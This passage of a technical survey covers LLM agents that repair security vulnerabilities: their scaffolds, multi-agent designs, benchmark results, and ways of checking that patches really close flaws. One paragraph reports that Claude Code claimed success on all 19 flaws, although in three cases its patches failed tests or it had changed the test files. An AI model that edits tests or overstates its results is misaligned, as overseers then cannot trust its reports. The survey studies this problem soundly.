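Fu and colleagues' system, AgenticRepair, also gathers evidence before editing. Its three specialist agents work in parallel, and each passes a short summary of its findings to the agent that writes the patch. That agent tests each patch and tries again if the patch fails.

One agent studies the structure of the code. It uses CodeQL to follow data across functions and files, and looks for risky memory operations. In md4c, this kind of context would include the fact that two fields of a record share a machine word.

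Another agent reruns the PoC under a debugger (GDB) and a memory checker (Valgrind) and records what the memory contained and how the program reached the failure. With this information, an agent can connect md4c's stray read to the `malloc` call in `md2html.c`, though the two are in different files.

The third searches the project's commit history for changes to the affected code. According to Fu and colleagues, an earlier optimisation of md4c had changed how the parser handled memory and created the conditions for the flaw. Commit history can also link files that no function call connects, since a commit records all the files its author changed together.

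AgenticRepair fixed 220 of SEC-bench's 300 flaws (73.3%), and 90 of those fixes edited more than one file. Smolagents, a simpler agent with the same model, GPT-5.2, fixed 44.7%. Fu and colleagues removed AgenticRepair's parts one at a time on 200 of the flaws to see which mattered. Their strict test requires the program to run the PoC without a sanitizer error and exit with a success code. The generous test ignores the exit code.

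| Version | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system, GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Without code structure | 73.5% | 76.5% |
| Without runtime behaviour | 74.5% | 77.5% |
| Without commit history | 73.0% | 77.0% |
| One agent in place of four | 30.5% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.0% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.0% | 19.0% |

Under the strict test, removing any one of the three kinds of context reduced the number of flaws repaired by one to four out of 200, which could easily be chance. Fu and colleagues conclude that the three kinds complement one another, but the results would fit just as well if each kind mostly repeated what the others provide, or if the agent that writes the patch found much of the same information with its own tools. A version with four agents and none of the three contexts would help to settle this, but they report none.

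Moving to a single agent lowered the score by 44.5 points under the strict test and 24 under the generous one. Nearly half of that loss came from patches that stopped the memory error but left the program ending with some other exit code. The single agent also did worse than plain Smolagents, which scored 45.0% on the same 200 flaws, so the extra material may have hindered an agent that had to handle all of it, much as it did in Wang and colleagues' study.

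Difficulty locating the faulty code was probably not the main reason AgenticRepair failed. Of its 80 failures, 53 came from malformed patch files that the system could not apply. In the image library exiv2, where it fixed only 2 of 10 flaws, all eight failed patches edited at least one file that the developers also changed. Its success rate differed modestly by type of flaw, at 74.7% for buffer overflows and 68.6% for use-after-free flaws.

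Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol has since scored 97.3%, higher than AgenticRepair, without separate agents to collect context. Neither score measures how often the agent found the root cause, because a patch that puts a guard in the wrong place can pass on SEC-bench.

### Whether it helps to know the place

Localisation does not seem to be the main obstacle to fixing ordinary bugs in Python and Java. Shi, Yang and Chen ran six recent localisation tools with three models and passed each tool's list of suspicious places in the code to a simple repair agent. In 17 of the 18 combinations, the agent fixed slightly fewer bugs than it did with no list. In 89% to 99% of runs without a list, agents opened at least one file that the reference patch changes. The lists mainly helped them get there sooner.

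The team then replaced the tools' guesses with correct information taken from the reference patches. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, the functions or other code elements to change, a description of the cause, or both. The table shows the percentage of bugs it fixed in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python bugs, and in 221 larger bugs from SWE-bench Pro:

| Information added to the bug report | Verified | Verified, location clues removed | Pro |
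|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4 | 68.4 | 50.2 |
| Correct locations | 76.2 | 73.0 | 53.8 |
| Cause | 77.8 | 75.4 | 52.9 |
| Both | 80.0 | 81.4 | 52.9 |

On SWE-bench Verified, telling agents the cause of a bug helped more than telling them its location, and telling them both helped most when the bug report contained few clues. An explanation of the cause may help agents that patch crashes even more, because the location they have can be precise but wrong, as it was for the mruby agent. But the agents in this test worked from written bug reports rather than sanitizer reports, the test ran each combination only once, and no repair system has a perfect description of the cause in practice.

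On SWE-bench Pro, the reference patches change 3.85 files on average. Giving models the correct locations raised their scores by less than four points, and also telling them the cause brought no further gain. For fixes of that size, much of the difficulty seems to be in making the edits.

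## How repair agents are built and how they coordinate edits

A language model only produces text. To repair a program, it needs software, called a scaffold or harness, that runs its searches, applies its edits, compiles the result and returns the output. *Reinforcement Building* (Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues, 2026) includes in the scaffold the agents' instructions and tools, the rules for passing work from one agent to another, stored notes, and limits such as a maximum number of steps.

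### One repair run, step by step

The model keeps nothing in memory between steps, so before each one the scaffold sends it the record of the run so far, called its context. The amount of context a model can take in is limited, and for the models that Lbath and colleagues tested, the limit was 131,072 tokens, about the length of a novel.

When a run starts, the context holds the instructions, a list of the tools, the description of the flaw and the sanitizer report. These are short, so nearly all of the context is free.

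The agent then requests the functions on the crash stack, their callers and the definitions of the data they use, and the scaffold adds each result to the context. This searching takes up most of a run. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) logged the tool calls of an agent running on GPT-5. In its 12 successful repairs, the agent made 451 calls, of which 274 read source code and only 39 edited it.

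In most agents, the model settles on a hypothesis about the vulnerability's cause while writing its reasoning between tool calls, rather than in a separate step. That reasoning stays in the context, so later steps may build on a wrong guess.

To make an edit, the model usually names a file, quotes the old code exactly and supplies the new code. The edit fails if the old code is missing from the file or appears more than once. Some scaffolds ask the model for a finished diff, which is riskier because the line counts and surrounding lines must also be right. Malformed patch files were AgenticRepair's most common failure. Other scaffolds avoid this problem by letting the model edit the files and then generating the diff with the version-control program.

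Next, the agent compiles the program, reruns the PoC and, if it can, runs the project's tests. Compiler errors and new sanitizer reports go into the context. After a failure, the agent may undo its edit, extend it or go back to searching. By now the context contains the original code, one or more failed patches and code from irrelevant files. The model has to work out which version of the code is currently in the repository.

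A run ends when the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit, which was 150 steps or 90 minutes of execution in Lbath and colleagues' tests. The model's own report of success isn't very reliable. Claude Code reported success on all 19 flaws that Xu and colleagues gave it, but in three cases the patched program failed its tests or the agent had changed the test files.

### Why several files are harder

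When a fix adds an argument that every caller must supply, the agent's context has to hold the function, all its callers and the place where each caller can get the value. The program won't compile until every call matches, so the agent can't test its diagnosis with only the first edit made, but the compiler errors will point to any callers it missed.

Agents get no such help when several files repeat the same mistake, because the program compiles after each edit and, as with the PHP flaw, the PoC may stop failing after the first one. *MemRepair* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in the image-processing program ImageMagick, where the developers had fixed memory leaks in two files, `operation.c` and `mogrify.c`. The repair agent fixed the leak in `operation.c`, which the PoC triggered, but missed those in `mogrify.c`. The benchmark counted this as a success.

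On long runs, scaffolds such as Claude Code's replace older steps with a summary to stay within the context limit. The agent may then have to reopen files it has already read, or it may lose track of a caller it had planned to change.

### Four ways to organise the work

Xu and colleagues compared four designs that, alone or in combination, cover the patching systems of all seven AIxCC finalists.

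In a *fixed pipeline*, ordinary code sets the order of the steps. It looks up the functions on the crash stack and puts them into one prompt with the crash report. The model returns corrected versions of whole functions, and the pipeline compiles and tests them. If they fail, it adds the failed patch and the error messages to the prompt and starts again. The model can't request more code, so it can't fix a cause that lies outside the functions in the prompt.

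A *single agent* chooses each step from a set of repair tools, as in the run described above. If a patch fails, the agent continues with that result in its context.

A *team of agents* divides the job. In Xu and colleagues' version, separate agents collect code, explain the root cause, plan the change, write it and test it. Another agent studies failures and sends the work back to an earlier stage. The agents share one record of the run, but to save space, the code collector leaves out its searches and passes on only the relevant code.

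A *general coding agent*, such as Claude Code, was not designed for security work. Claude Code can run any shell command, write its own search scripts and keep a to-do list. Across the 19 flaws, it ran 234 shell commands, read files 140 times and made 30 edits.

The team built the first three designs in a common framework and tested all four on 19 Java flaws from the contest. Each system received the PoC, the functional tests and the code change that had introduced the flaw. A repair counted as successful if the patch was plausible, meaning that it stopped the PoC and passed the tests. The token figures are medians over each design's successful repairs of the 17 flaws that at least two configurations fixed.

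| Design | Fixed, GPT-5 | Fixed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Median tokens, GPT-5 | Median tokens, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | 12 | 10 | 8,000 | 37,000 |
| Single agent | 12 | 13 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Team of agents | 13 | 8 | 92,000 | 111,000 |
| Claude Code | – | 16 | – | 179,000 |

Claude Code fixed three more flaws than the single agent that used the same model, but its median repair used about twice as many tokens. The single agent's token use was less predictable. It used more than two million tokens on each of two repairs, while Claude Code never used more than 367,000 on one.

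The team fixed one more flaw than the single agent with GPT-5 and five fewer with Sonnet 4.5. The test covered only 19 flaws, so differences of one or two mean little. Eight of the team's 13 repairs with GPT-5 went through the stages once and took five agent calls each. The three hardest took 42, 42 and 60 calls because failed patches kept returning to earlier stages. Xu and colleagues conclude that the overhead of coordination can cancel out the gains from specialisation.

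One of the bugs Claude Code failed to fix was an endless loop in the coordination service ZooKeeper. A function counted the colons in a server address, but after each colon it searched again from the start of the address and found the same one. Claude Code made an edit, judged it sufficient and stopped without testing it against every PoC. All six specialised configurations fixed the loop, with the GPT-5 team using about 586,000 tokens and the GPT-5 pipeline about 2,900. A scaffold that requires a passing test before accepting a patch would probably have prevented Claude Code's failure, whatever its other features.

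General coding agents also outscored the leading contest systems on the benchmark by Shen and colleagues.

A team of agents can still be useful because its members may fix different flaws. *ExploreRepair* (2026) describes three agents, one that starts from a map of how the code fits together, one from the code's intended behaviour, and one from the PoC. With GPT-5.6 Luna, they fixed 36.1%, 29.6% and 33.7% of the flaws in the test set respectively, and 40.8% were fixed by at least one of them. To collect all of those repairs, a system would have to know which patches would pass the benchmark's hidden tests, but ExploreRepair can only compare the agents' reasoning and patches.

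### EviRepair: reviewing the evidence before the patch

One agent's mistake can end up in the code when specialised agents pass their findings straight to the agent that writes the patch, as in AgenticRepair. *EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a review between diagnosis and repair, and another after the repair.

A coordinator first reads the report and the repository and lists hypotheses. Each hypothesis names a suspected entry point for the attacker's input, a dangerous operation that the input may reach, and a type of flaw. Three agents then investigate in parallel without seeing each other's findings. One traces whether the input can travel from the entry point to the dangerous operation. Another writes a script that reproduces the flaw, with a check that distinguishes vulnerable from safe behaviour. The third works out which inputs the program must block and which it must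 still accept.

An evidence reviewer examines the findings and reruns some of the scripts. It checks that all three agents describe the same flaw, that their findings cover the claims in the report, and that the reproduction script is fit to test a patch. Its instructions forbid it to accept a claim just because several agents agree on it or the report states it. They also warn about specific problems, such as a script that prints "PASS" when it has demonstrated the flaw, or one that tests a copy of the faulty code and would therefore give the same result after the repair. If something is wrong, the reviewer specifies what is missing, and the coordinator sends only the responsible agents back to work.

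The accepted findings become a structured record that the team calls the vulnerability model. It has five parts:

- the root cause, with its location and the supporting evidence
- the path the attacker's input takes through the code
- the reproduction script and its check
- the inputs that the patched program must block
- the behaviour that the patch must preserve.

A second coordinator turns this record into a validation matrix, a list of test cases with their expected results. For the web shop that shows customers each other's invoices, one row might test that the shop refuses a request for another customer's invoice, and another that customers can still see their own. Other rows check that the patch applies cleanly and that the project builds. The matrix also includes claims that the diagnosis couldn't confirm, marked as unverified. The coordinator then proposes two to four fixes and prefers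 the one that changes legitimate behaviour the least.

One agent then writes the patch and runs every row of the matrix. A separate reviewer sees the vulnerability model, the completed matrix and the diff, but not the reasoning behind the patch. It can reject a patch that passes every row, because the system wrote the matrix and may have left something out. Its checklist includes sibling paths that still reach the dangerous operation.

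The team compared EviRepair with two general coding agents, Codex and the open-source OpenCode, using three models for each. They tested on SEC-bench and on the 230 flaws in PatchEval (Wei and colleagues) that come with runnable tests. Those 230 flaws are in Go, Python and JavaScript, and the agent receives only a description, without a PoC. The table gives the percentage of flaws fixed.

| Model | PatchEval: Codex | PatchEval: OpenCode | PatchEval: EviRepair | SEC-bench: Codex | SEC-bench: OpenCode | SEC-bench: EviRepair |
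|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 78.3 | 87.8 | 89.1 | 73.0 | 90.0 | 96.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.4 | 60.9 | 73.0 | 62.0 | 77.3 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 67.0 | 75.2 | 52.7 | 82.7 | 89.0 |

EviRepair came first in all six comparisons. On average it fixed 79.1% of the vulnerabilities in PatchEval and 93.1% of those in SEC-bench, compared with 71.9% and 83.3% for OpenCode. It gained most on authorisation flaws in PatchEval, where a fix depends on knowing exactly which requests to allow, and on use-after-free and null-pointer errors in SEC-bench, which often crash far from their cause. It had no advantage on flaws that let an attacker make a server send requests to other machines, probably because the test environment had no network access and the reproduction scripts couldn't detect such requests.

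To see what each stage contributed, Shi, Liu and colleagues reran PatchEval with GLM-5.2 and replaced parts of the system with a single agent:

| Version | Fixed (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete EviRepair | 73.0 |
| One agent for diagnosis | 69.1 |
| One agent for the patch stage | 67.8 |
| One agent for everything | 60.9 |

Replacing both stages lowered performance by 12 points, more than the combined losses from replacing each one separately. The team's explanation is that each stage can catch mistakes the other misses.

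The figure for one agent exactly matches OpenCode's score with the same model in all three languages, so it is probably just OpenCode's result. Codex, another general agent, fixed 67.4% with that model, which is close to what EviRepair managed with either stage reduced to one agent. The full design therefore gains 12 points over OpenCode and less than 6 over Codex.

EviRepair's patch stage can't revise the diagnosis, so if the evidence reviewer approves a wrong root cause, every later check relies on it. The vulnerability model describes a single cause and a single path, and EviRepair's advantage disappears on the few fixes that span three or more files. It may take up to five hours per flaw, as could its competitors. The team acknowledges extra model calls and cost but gives no figures.

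### A staged workflow with a smaller gain

*Agentic AI Framework for Web Vulnerability Detection, Mitigation and Patching* (Liu and Xie, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, also tested independent review on the same 230 flaws, with a less encouraging result. It split the work into analysis, repair and verification. The analysis agent lists hypotheses, each with its location, supporting evidence and any gaps in that evidence. The repair agent writes the patch, and the verifier can send it back once. The verifier receives a short summary of the analysis because, in early trials, the full version made it more likely to adopt the analysis agent's conclusions.

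With DeepSeek V4 Pro throughout, the staged workflow fixed 78 flaws and a single agent fixed 73. Both fixed the same 66 flaws, while 12 were fixed only by the staged workflow and 7 only by the single agent, so the difference in totals could easily be chance. The staged workflow cost 51% more per flaw, about 22 cents against 14.

The verifier triggered 46 revisions. Three turned a failing patch into a passing one, and one did the reverse. In 36 cases, the patch failed both before and after.

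Some individual cases show why a separate analysis might help when the same flaw occurs in several places. GenericSetup, a configuration tool for the web framework Zope, exposed snapshots of a site's settings. One function created the snapshot files and another created the folders that held them. The single agent restricted access to the folders but not the files, while the staged workflow restricted both. But the analysis could also lead the repair agent to a patch that failed the benchmark's test. For an authorisation flaw in another project, the staged workflow added a permission check, which may well be a reasonable fix, but the test accepted only a patch that removed the requested operation.

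Liu and Xie's agents could run small checks but worked mostly by reading, and their verifier often had nothing it could execute. EviRepair builds a reproduction script first and makes its reviewers use it. This may explain much of the difference between the two systems' gains, although neither study tested it. The absolute scores are too far apart to compare. EviRepair's single-agent competitors fixed 61% to 88% of these flaws, while Liu and Xie's single agent fixed 32%, and Liu and Xie found broken scripts and missing dependencies in some of the benchmark's tests.

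### Learning from earlier repairs

Unlike the systems described so far, which start each repair from scratch, MemRepair gives its agents three stores of past experience. The largest contains 14,063 published fixes for known vulnerabilities. Another holds MemRepair's own successful repairs, each with a short note on why it worked. The third holds failed patches, each with the change that made it pass.

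For a new flaw, MemRepair looks for earlier cases of the same type in the same project and language. If it finds fewer than two, it looks in other projects. One agent uses these examples to choose where to edit, and another uses them to write the patch. A third runs the checks. If the PoC test still fails, the system looks for a new location. If the PoC test passes but other tests now fail, it keeps the location and rewrites the patch, using similar past failures and their corrections as a guide. Between attempts, it reduces the log to the files visited, the edits made and the errors. It stops after three failed patches.

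On the 200 SEC-bench flaws that have CVEs, with DeepSeek-V3.2, the results were:

| Version | Fixed (%) |
|---|---|
| Repair loop without memory | 36.0 |
| Published fixes only | 42.0 |
| Own successful repairs only | 48.0 |
| Failed patches and corrections only | 50.5 |
| All three | 58.0 |
| OpenHands, a general agent, same model | 38.5 |

Without memory, the loop did slightly worse than OpenHands. General lessons also helped more than the text of old fixes. For example, a size calculation in the multimedia program GPAC overflowed, so the program reserved too small a buffer. OpenHands corrected the calculation but left a later copy into the buffer unprotected. MemRepair's memory included the lesson that checking the allocation isn't enough, and its patch added a check just before the copy.

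These scores depend on generous conditions. After each attempt, MemRepair runs the same checks that the benchmark uses for grading. Liu, Lian and colleagues gave OpenHands the same checking tool, so that comparison is fair. MemRepair's lead over the published scores of agents without the tool is less informative. MemRepair also adds to its two stores of its own experience as it works through the benchmark, so later repairs benefit from earlier ones, often in the same project. It excludes the flaw's own CVE and later fixes from the same project, but it could still use an earlier fix for a closely related flaw. Such fixes would help in real maintenance too, though only for projects with a long record.

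*ContraFix* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reuses past repairs, but gains more from running the program. One agent changes the PoC slightly to produce some inputs that still crash the program and some that don't. Another records the values of variables near the failure in both groups and looks for differences. In one mruby flaw, four variables were involved at the point of failure, but only the number of arguments distinguished a crash (63) from a safe run (62). With GPT-5-mini, a patch-writing agent alone fixed 48.0% of the same 200 flaws. Comparing crashing and safe runs raised this to 75.0%, and adding memory of past repairs raised it to 84.0%.

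When a patch fails, ContraFix keeps the patch, its new error report, the previous diagnosis and the commands that recorded the variables, so the next attempt can refine the diagnosis without starting over. Only 2 of its 168 successful repairs needed a third round.

### Do better models make elaborate scaffolds unnecessary?

There is good evidence that the choice of scaffold matters less with stronger models, at least for passing automatic checks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agents for general tasks, compares scores on ordinary software bugs. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. With Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, three scaffolds scored between 73.2% and 77.6%, and a deliberately minimal one reached 76.8%. The pattern partly holds for security repair. On PatchEval, EviRepair led the better general agent by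 8.3 points with Qwen3.8-27B but by only 1.3 points, or three flaws, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol already passes nearly all of SEC-bench, so a more elaborate system could gain almost nothing there.

A scaffold that suits one model may not suit another. With Qwen3.8-27B, Codex fixed 52.7% of SEC-bench and OpenCode fixed 82.7%, though both are general agents. OpenAI develops Codex for its own models, which may explain the gap. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites work showing that agents trained with a minimal scaffold get much worse when their tools change.

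Lbath and colleagues took this further by building a scaffold automatically for each model. They started with one agent and a shell. In each round, the model tried to fix 24 flaws, twice each, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, studied the attempts and proposed changes to the instructions, tools and division of work. The system kept a change only if it raised the success rate on other flaws. On three benchmarks, the resulting scaffolds improved three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, by 10.6 to 36.1 percentage points. A scaffold built for one model did not necessarily help another, and each model gained most from its own.

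Scaffolds still matter a lot for weaker and cheaper models. ContraFix with GPT-5-mini fixed 84.0% of its SEC-bench flaws at 32 cents each, while smolagents with the larger GPT-5.2 fixed little more than half as many at 50 cents each. Organisations that can't send their code to an outside company may have to use weaker models.

It is still unclear whether scaffolds improve repairs by the strongest models, mainly because the scores come from tests. Reviewers preferred Kumushi's patches to those of Codex although the two systems' scores were level, so a scaffold may improve a repair without changing its score. Shi, Liu and colleagues did not run EviRepair with any of the leading closed models. With those models, EviRepair's own reviewers would have fewer test failures to prevent, so their benefit would have to appear in the quality of the patches.

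## Checking that a patch closes the flaw and preserves behaviour

Most of the scores given so far count patches that passed some automatic check. Checks vary widely in strength, from the weakest, which shows only that the patched program compiles, to the strongest in regular use, an expert reading the code. Each catches some wrong patches that weaker ones miss but still accepts others.

### Compiling and rerunning the PoC

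Compiling shows only that the new code is valid. Al-Maamari (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail*, asked a Gemini Flash model to fix 64 Java flaws. Of the patches for flaws caused by poor input checking, 95% compiled but none fixed the flaw.

Rerunning the proof-of-concept exploit (PoC) checks whether the patch closes the reported flaw, but a PoC can also fail for unrelated reasons, such as a missing software package. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore runs each PoC in two isolated copies of the same environment, one with the vulnerable program and one with the patched program. The PoC must work in the first and fail in the second, and since nothing else differs, the patch must be the reason it fails.

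The team began with 448 CVEs in Python projects, used a language model to search almost 2,500 linked web pages for working PoCs, and ended with 23 flaws. Twelve models each received only the files that contained the flaw, and had to find the mistake and write a finished diff. The best model fixed 5 of the 23, and the models fixed about 7% on average. In most failures the model had misidentified the flaw, and many other patches were malformed or incomplete. Telling the model the type of flaw, or letting it revise its patch over several rounds, made little difference.

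These low scores are probably due more to the models of the time and the way they had to work than to the strictness of the test. A patch only had to block the PoC to succeed, so one that switched off the vulnerable feature would have passed.

Some flaws don't trigger on every run. Zhang and colleagues report that one contest flaw in systemd caused a crash only on the second run, and that several systems discarded a valid PoC because they had tried it only once. Testing only once could also make a useless patch look successful. Other teams guard against this, for example by running each PoC ten times. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2Patch*, also record a timeout or a failed build as inconclusive, so that a patch gets no credit for breaking the test.

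Even a careful rerun of the proof of concept (PoC) can miss an unfixed flaw. A public dataset lists one commit as the fix for an overflow in the graphics library Skia, but Shen and colleagues found that the commit only changed how the fuzzing program interpreted its input. The old PoC no longer triggered the failure, but the overflow was still there.

### The project's own tests

A project's tests catch patches that break behaviour its developers thought to test. They usually date from before anyone knew of the flaw, so they may not touch the code around it. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured how much this matters on 112 past bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust. Maintainers often add tests when they fix a bug, and the team ran those new tests as well as the existing ones. The table shows the percentage of bugs for which each model's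 patch passed:

| Model | PoC | Existing tests | Maintainers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7 | 97.3 | 43.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8 | 94.6 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2 | 94.6 | 60.7 |

Nearly every patch passed the existing tests, so those tests did little to separate good patches from bad ones. About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that blocked the proof-of-concept exploit failed the maintainers' new tests. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) had found a similar gap on 209 flaws: over 40% of the patches that passed the basic tests failed the new ones.

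A bug in PHP's `range()` function, which builds a list of values between two end points, shows what the new tests add. If one end point was a number and the other an array, PHP treated both as text and crashed. The developers corrected the way PHP classifies the two values. A more defensive patch could instead raise an error just before the crash unless both values are text. This patch also blocks the PoC and passes the old tests, but it rejects a number paired with text, which PHP is supposed to accept. Only the developers' new test catches this mistake.

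The maintainers' tests don't exist until someone has fixed the bug, so they can help grade repair systems but can't guide a repair. They can also cause a correct patch to be graded as a failure. In the web framework Fiber, an agent fixed the flaw and updated a test file that the maintainers had also changed. The grading program couldn't apply the maintainers' changes on top of the agent's, so it recorded a failure. Such conflicts occurred in about 32% of cases in one full run. Le and colleagues now restore the test files before grading.

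A project's tests may also miss the flaw. In Al-Maamari's study, 112 patches passed all the functional tests, and the attack still worked against 33 of them.

### Other inputs that reach the same flaw

A patch can block the PoC but still let a slightly different input trigger the same flaw. In P2Patch, one agent patches the program and another then looks for a new input that triggers the same flaw in the patched version. The second agent found one in 41 of 101 runs, on flaws in C, C++ and Java. That count is an upper bound, since the system doesn't verify that each new input is different in kind from the last. The patches also came from a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

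P2Patch adds every such input to the list that the next patch must block. To see whether this helped, Iranmanesh and colleagues tested patches on further PoCs that they wrote by hand and never showed to the agents. The final patches blocked 84.7% of the handwritten PoCs that the official fix blocks, compared with 78.1% for a single attempt without the loop. The loop raised the average cost from $0.45 to $2.09 per flaw.

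The official fixes were also incomplete for 40 of the 101 flaws, where some of the team's hand-written PoCs still worked after the fix. Developers later closed 14 of these gaps, one of them nine and a half years after the original fix. A check that treats the official fix as complete may therefore accept a patch with the same gap.

Running more PoCs cannot detect a patch that removes too much functionality, because every PoC fails once the program no longer performs the vulnerable operation at all.

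### Output on harmless inputs

To catch such patches, a checker can run the original and patched programs on inputs that don't trigger the flaw and compare the results. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) gives an example from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The program translated a name into a number and used it as a position in an array without checking whether it was too large. The developers' fix rejects numbers that are too large, but an incorrect patch rejects every name that translates successfully. The incorrect patch compiles and blocks the PoC, and it passes the project's tests because none of them uses an ordinary name. Comparing the two programs on such a name exposes the mistake, because the original creates a file and the patched one doesn't.

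DeepDiff records the values that each version of the program writes in the affected function and flags any difference. It flagged 64% of 251 wrong patches, while checking only for build failures and new crashes on the same inputs flagged 6%. DeepDiff also flagged 18% of 134 correct patches, since a good fix sometimes changes behaviour on purpose. In another OpenSC flaw, the original program ignored certain error codes and carried on. With the developers' fix, it stops and reports the error, which is an improvement but changes the result for inputs that had never crashed.

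The share of wrong patches that testing catches depends heavily on the choice of inputs. Sarker and Lahiri caught only 10% of wrong patches with inputs made by altering the PoC, but 64% when a model read each patch and suggested inputs on which it might go wrong. They made the wrong patches themselves by introducing errors, such as a reversed condition, into developers' single-function fixes. Agents make other kinds of mistakes, so the detection rate on real agent patches could be quite different.

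### Reading the patch

An expert can notice errors that none of the inputs triggered. When Zhang and colleagues reviewed two agents' patches for the contest flaws, they found 20 of Claude Code's 53 plausible patches and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 to be wrong. Reviewing each agent's patches for the 63 flaws took one person about a week. Wang and colleagues, who built Kumushi, consider expert review usually reliable but too slow for the number of flaws now waiting for a fix.

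Ordinary reviewers work faster and are influenced by more than correctness. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, gave 111 master's students and 14 professionals four real flaws, with two plausible patches for each. They had at most 75 minutes in total and judged the patches from screenshots. Besides correctness, they favoured patches that made clear how they removed the flaw, seemed to preserve the program's behaviour and looked easy to install.

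The researchers then told participants that a person had written one of the two patches and a language model the other, though models had written both. Most participants ignored this, but some switched to the supposedly human patch, and a few admitted that they did so because of the supposed authorship. The study didn't test how often people approve a wrong patch, but it suggests that a hurried reviewer may well approve a clear but mistaken one, especially if it carries a colleague's name.

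### How PatchBench works

PatchBench, the benchmark by Shen and colleagues, combines several of these checks and applies them to flaws that are hard to locate. Its 213 tasks cover 16 types of flaw in 32 C and C++ projects. For each task, an agent receives the repository, a PoC, the sanitizer report and commands to compile the program and rerun the PoC.

The team wanted flaws whose true fix lies off the crash stack, because agents tend to patch a function on it, as in the mruby case. For each candidate they recorded two lists of functions. One is the crash stack, *C*. The other, *P*, lists the functions that were active when the program, running the PoC, first reached the code that the developers later changed. The overlap between them is the number of functions on both lists, divided by the number of different functions on the two lists together:

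*overlap* = |*P* ∩ *C*| / |*P* ∪ *C*|

A flaw qualifies if the developers' fix is off the crash stack and the overlap is at most one half.

Suppose an image viewer crashes with `main`, `open_file`, `draw` and `copy_row` on the call stack. The mistake is in `read_width`, which the program reached earlier through `main`, `open_file` and `read_header`. The two call stacks share two of their six distinct functions, so the overlap is one third and the flaw qualifies.

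Now suppose the crash stack is `main`, `open_file`, `read_header` and `copy_name`. The lists share three functions out of five, an overlap of 0.6, so the team would leave the flaw out. `read_width` isn't on the stack here either, but `read_header` is, and it calls `read_width` directly. An agent reading up the stack would soon find the mistake.

The team then moved each flaw into newer code, to make it harder for a model to reproduce a fix it had memorised. They reversed the developers' fix to get a change that puts the flaw back, and searched the project's later history for the newest version in which this change still worked. This meant that the program compiled, the PoC caused the same sanitizer error, and the developers' fix removed that error. They then altered the code around the flaw without changing what it did, for example by renaming variables, swapping blocks or moving a condition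 into a new function.

The researchers also examined the developers' fix for each task by hand. They dropped the task if the fix missed the root cause, and removed any unrelated changes. The resulting fix is the reference patch, and the program with this patch applied is the standard for correct behaviour.

To test patches, the team generated inputs by fuzzing the vulnerable program in two ten-minute stages. The first stage used a directed fuzzer, which starts from the PoC and generates inputs that follow its path through the program up to some branch and then leave it. The second used the project's normal fuzzer to explore the program more widely. The directed stage produced a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, compared with 4 for the normal stage.

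Each input then ran on both the vulnerable program and the reference version. Inputs that caused the reported error in the vulnerable program but not in the reference version went into a crashing set, along with the original PoC. Inputs that caused no error in either went into a harmless set. An agent's patch has to meet two conditions:

- **Security:** no input in the crashing set may cause a sanitizer error. The program can either reject the input or process it safely.
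- **Semantics:** harmless inputs must cause no sanitizer error and must give the same output as in the reference version. The patched program must also pass every unit test that the reference version passes.

Depending on the program, the output may be a decoded value, a file or a function's return value. The reference version already includes the behaviour changes that a correct fix makes, so those changes don't cause false alarms, as they did with DeepDiff.

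### What agents scored

Shen and colleagues tested eight general coding agents and the three best systems from AIxCC. Each could spend $5 per task, except Atlantis, which could spend $20 because it runs four sets of agents at once. None had web access. The table gives the percentage of tasks for which the patch passed each check. A task counts as solved if its patch passes both.

| Agent | PoC | Security | Semantics | Solved |
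|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 81.2 | 70.0 | 58.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 92.0 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 48.4 |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0 | 71.8 | 62.0 | 47.9 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 44.1 |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 72.3 | 58.2 | 64.8 | 42.7 |
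| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 56.8 | 42.3 |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 38.0 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 48.8 | 60.6 | 31.5 |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | 46.5 | 39.9 | 51.6 | 29.6 |

The top three agents blocked over 97% of the proof-of-concept exploits (PoCs) but solved only 57% to 59% of the tasks. On average, the 11 agents blocked 83.1% of PoCs and solved 45.3% of tasks, so a check that only reruns the PoC overstates success by a factor of 1.83. It also misranks agents. OpenHands with GPT-5 blocked far more PoCs than OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks.

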